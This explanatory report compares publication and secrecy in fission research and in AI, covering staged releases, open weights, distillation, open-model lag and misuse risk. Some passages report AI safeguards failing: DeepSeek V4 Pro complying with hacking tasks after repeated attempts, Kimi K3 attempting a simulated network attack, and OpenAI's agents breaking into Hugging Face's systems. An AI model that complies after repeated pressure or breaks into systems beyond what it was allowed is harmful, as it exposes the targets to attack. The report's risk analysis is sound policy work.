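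The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to one published letter. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. Another reason was a news service's false report that the Washington group had made the French discovery first. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as it knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded the team. In assurance game terms, the French did not trust the others enough to hold back.

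A paper published on April 22 estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced physicists in Britain and Germany that a chain reaction was a real possibility. They alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Publication therefore helped start a race, though we can't know how much it contributed. Fission was already public, and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves a few months later.

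The second attempt began after war broke out in September 1939. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States had not. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors. In 1940 a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep secret his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In June two Berkeley physicists published a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing its relevance to bombs. Protests over this paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to set up a committee that read papers on fission before journals printed them. Authors could expect the papers it held back to be published later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission.

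German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, so they gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Fermi's unpublished figure would have exposed the mistake, and Weart says publishing it "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. A drawback of the secrecy was that the British, who were on the same side, also went on regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

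Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the fall of France had frightened people. He also needed only the cooperation of journal editors, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, and he could protect authors' credit. AI research has no such bottleneck, because researchers post papers online themselves. A company that keeps a method secret can also still sell products based on it.

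### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI tried temporary secrecy in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper on the model but released only the smallest of four sizes, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in May, August and November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the intervals left time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

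Others replicated OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model in about six months. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did it by adapting published code from a similar model and using computing time from Google worth an estimated $50,000. They released their model before OpenAI released its own, arguing that many others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, also announced a replication and said he would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after people argued with him.

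When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated groups could replicate language models without a release. We can't tell from the lack of misuse whether the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI had also published its method, so the delay tested withholding a model while explaining how to build it. It gained only six months because students could cover the training cost with donated computing. A leading model now costs thousands of times as much to train, so withholding the weights keeps far more people from having such a model, though not well-funded competitors who can build their own.

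Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Later developers copied this example, with mixed results. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

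### From open papers to secrecy

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped explaining its method. The technical report gave test results but not the model's size, training data, hardware or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Both reasons favour secrecy, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Google became more secretive for commercial reasons. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design underlying all the GPT models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which started the commercial race. This is probably the best example in AI of publication helping a competitor. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told researchers to share their work only after the company had turned it into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google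 DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

Secrecy has delayed rivals by very different amounts of time. Google and Anthropic took about a year to match GPT-4, with Gemini Ultra in February 2024 and Claude 3 Opus in March. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the method behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. OpenAI kept both methods secret, so cost is a likelier explanation for the difference than secrecy alone. GPT-4 took an enormous training run, while developers could add reasoning to a model they already had.

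### Meta's LLaMA

Meta chose to release its models openly while OpenAI was abandoning that practice. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In July, Meta released Llama 2 openly and permitted most commercial uses.

Some effects of releasing a model's weights are easy to trace, because anything built on the weights contains them. Less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, Stanford researchers had turned its smallest version into a chatbot, Alpaca, for under $600 by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted LLaMA for intelligence work. Neither group could have trained such a model from scratch so cheaply. But LLaMA was behind the best closed models, so these cases are evidence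 that followers gained ground, not that the leaders went faster.

Meta has since moved away from openness. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, but Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. Meta said it planned to release open versions "eventually", according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One reason for the change may be that Meta was close to the lead. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Muse Spark scored 155, close to the 158 of the best model then available and well above the 150 of the best open ones. This fits the view of Mladenovic and colleagues, who expect a team to have less reason to open its models as it gets closer to the lead.

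### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025, with open weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A great deal happened over the following weeks, and people credited much of it to R1:

| What followed | Evidence that R1 caused it |
|---|---|
| The chip maker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value on January 27 | Strong: investors were reacting to DeepSeek |
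| OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31 | Weak: in December it had already announced a launch around the end of January |
| OpenAI priced o3-mini 63% below the earlier o1-mini | Uncertain: OpenAI had often cut prices before |
| Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward | Fairly strong: he said so in response to R1, but didn't say which releases or by how much |
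| Baidu, a Chinese company, gave up its policy of keeping models closed | Strong: Baidu cited DeepSeek |
| Meta, Alphabet and Amazon announced much higher spending for 2025 | Weak: data centres take years to plan, and Microsoft had announced its own $80 billion plan before R1 |

Altman's remark is the closest any leading company in this record comes to admitting that an open release made it hurry. But a closed R1 at the same price would also have worried OpenAI, because it would still have shown that a strong competitor was close behind. Baidu's change of policy is easier to attribute to openness itself. Altman also said that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and the company released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August.

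The fall in Nvidia's shares suggests that investors expected cheap models to reduce demand for chips, but AI companies went on to spend more. If the companies had agreed with the investors, R1 might have slowed the race by making winning look less valuable.

R1 probably did little commercial damage. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used it for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. By August 2026, closed models faced cheaper competition from several Chinese companies whose models customers can adapt and run themselves (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). American companies still had massive demand for their models, according to the article *GLM-5.3* in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. Price competition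 from open models could eventually leave the leading companies with less money for research, but there is little sign of that so far.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. If an open model has to score strictly higher than a closed one to catch up, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

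For its main figure, Epoch uses an easier standard because the scores are uncertain. It re-estimates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons. The average lag from January to May 2026 was four months by this standard and six months by the stricter one.

Other measurements test different things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers hacking skills. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on a test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with private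 questions.

| Measurement | What it covers | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Digital Watch on CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
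| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that open developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Epoch gives this as one reason its own figure may be too low. On unfamiliar work, an open model is probably closer to eight months behind than four.

The gap between open and closed models shows no clear trend. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. On hacking, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released in most of 2025. Epoch's four-month figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's new range, but it comes from different tests. In the LessWrong analysis, the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

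Kimi K3 shows how a single release can give a misleading impression of the gap between Chinese and American models. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the best American models in a comparison of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

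All these figures compare publicly available models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the open developer is seven months behind. Interconnects argues that American companies' months of testing before release are probably the largest reason Chinese companies seem to keep up, and that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models internally. Longer testing by American companies would therefore make open models look closer without improving them.

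### How advances spread without publication

The leading companies have published little about their methods since 2023, yet open models have stayed within months of theirs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep up. Ideas spread as researchers gossip and change jobs. Once rivals know that something is possible, they also put effort into it that they would not have risked before. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

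Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, probably helps followers most. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on a harder science test where R1 scored 72%. A much smaller model scored only 34% on the science test. About four billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

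Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten. If it cut the need by a factor of four, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips would compete as if it had 40% as many as the leader. Copying a method also takes time, since the follower must work out what matters and then train a new model, perhaps for three months. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish. Epoch therefore expects followers to stay close behind without overtaking, unless they get more chips or make a breakthrough.

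These channels limit what secrecy about methods can achieve, because any company that sells access to a model also lets rivals learn from it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic made Claude harder to distil by stopping users from editing conversation histories in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning, and by strengthening the separation between its models. Such measures may slow copying, but only restricting access to the model would stop it.

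The record therefore doesn't show how much further behind followers would be if nobody published anything. Open developers learn from one another's papers as well as from closed models, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave all of them a recipe for training reasoning models. The record does suggest that one leader's decision to publish or withhold a method usually shifts the race by months, and that computing power matters more.

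### How much risk a release adds

Open release also raises concerns about misuse, because criminals can download the weights too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Under this approach, analysts name a specific threat, then assess how serious it is without the open model, what defences exist, how much risk the model adds, and how easily defenders could deal with that added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the misuse studies they reviewed left out some of these steps, and concluded that there was too little evidence to determine how much risk open models added.

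*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) accepts that open release has brought large benefits but argues that some models may soon be too dangerous to release this way. It recommends looking for other ways to get the same benefits, such as staged release and access for approved researchers. The two papers disagree less than their reputations suggest, because Kapoor and colleagues were mostly assessing existing models, while Seger and colleagues were concerned with stronger future ones.

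OpenAI applied both ideas before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little danger.

This reasoning has a weakness when many developers use it. Suppose each developer will release a model only if it adds no more than 1 unit of risk to what is already available. After ten releases, each slightly stronger than the last, the risk can have risen by 10 units, though no single release broke the rule. Safety policies that let a company match its least careful rival have a similar problem. A developer can use marginal risk to decide whether to release one model, but somebody also has to set a limit on the total.

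How much Kimi K3's release added also depends on what it is compared with. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack on which UK AISI and CAISI tested K3. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, and the best closed models six or seven times, so K3 added no new ability. But the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the tests, and those safeguards are on in the public versions. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. K3 therefore added a weaker version of the same ability, in a form that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

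Safeguards on open models remain generally weak, and users can sometimes bypass them without retraining the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after a few repeated attempts. A more promising method is to remove dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of a model's training data, and the model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use such information if a user supplied it. Filtering would also be harder for hacking, because a model that can't recognise security flaws is worse at programming.

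Actual misuse is easier to find than it was in 2019. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. It is unclear whether the attackers could have done the same without open models. Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, though Anthropic could at least detect the campaign and ban the accounts.

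### Defenders and researchers

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

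Evidence from later in the year supports his point about speed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A defender with the same model might find the flaw sooner, but would still have to get the fix onto every user's computer.

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders who get early access to the strongest closed models have perhaps four to seven months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag helps only if the closed developer shares its model with defenders promptly, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

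Open release also helps safety researchers, because some of their work requires model weights, and outsiders can rarely get the weights of closed models. This includes some of the work done by UK AISI's Model Transparency team. Much of this research doesn't require the newest model, so a developer could give researchers most of what they need, at much less risk, by releasing models that are a generation or two old.

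### Who ends up with control

Many people who defend open release worry less about misuse than about a few companies controlling AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, took this fear seriously but thought complete openness and complete secrecy were both bad. She suggested publishing the part of an advanced system's code that defines its goals and keeping secret the part that makes it good at achieving them. Outsiders could then check whose values the system served without being able to run it.

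Open weights already let a hospital or a small country run a model on its own computers without sending data abroad, and the developer can't raise the price, change the model or cut off access. Competition from open models also saves users money. On one of UK AISI's tests, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as the older of the Anthropic models. A rule against open release would remove these benefits, and people who propose one should say what would replace them.

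Open release does much less to spread power at the capability frontier. A company that uses its best unreleased model to build the next one keeps that advantage whatever others publish. The strongest open models now come mostly from a few Chinese companies, so how well open models check the power of American companies depends on those developers and the Chinese government. Webster reports that the government places equal emphasis on openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. According to Epoch, Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, has already shown signs of releasing fewer open models. If the others did the same, the models already released would remain available but fall further behind closed ones.
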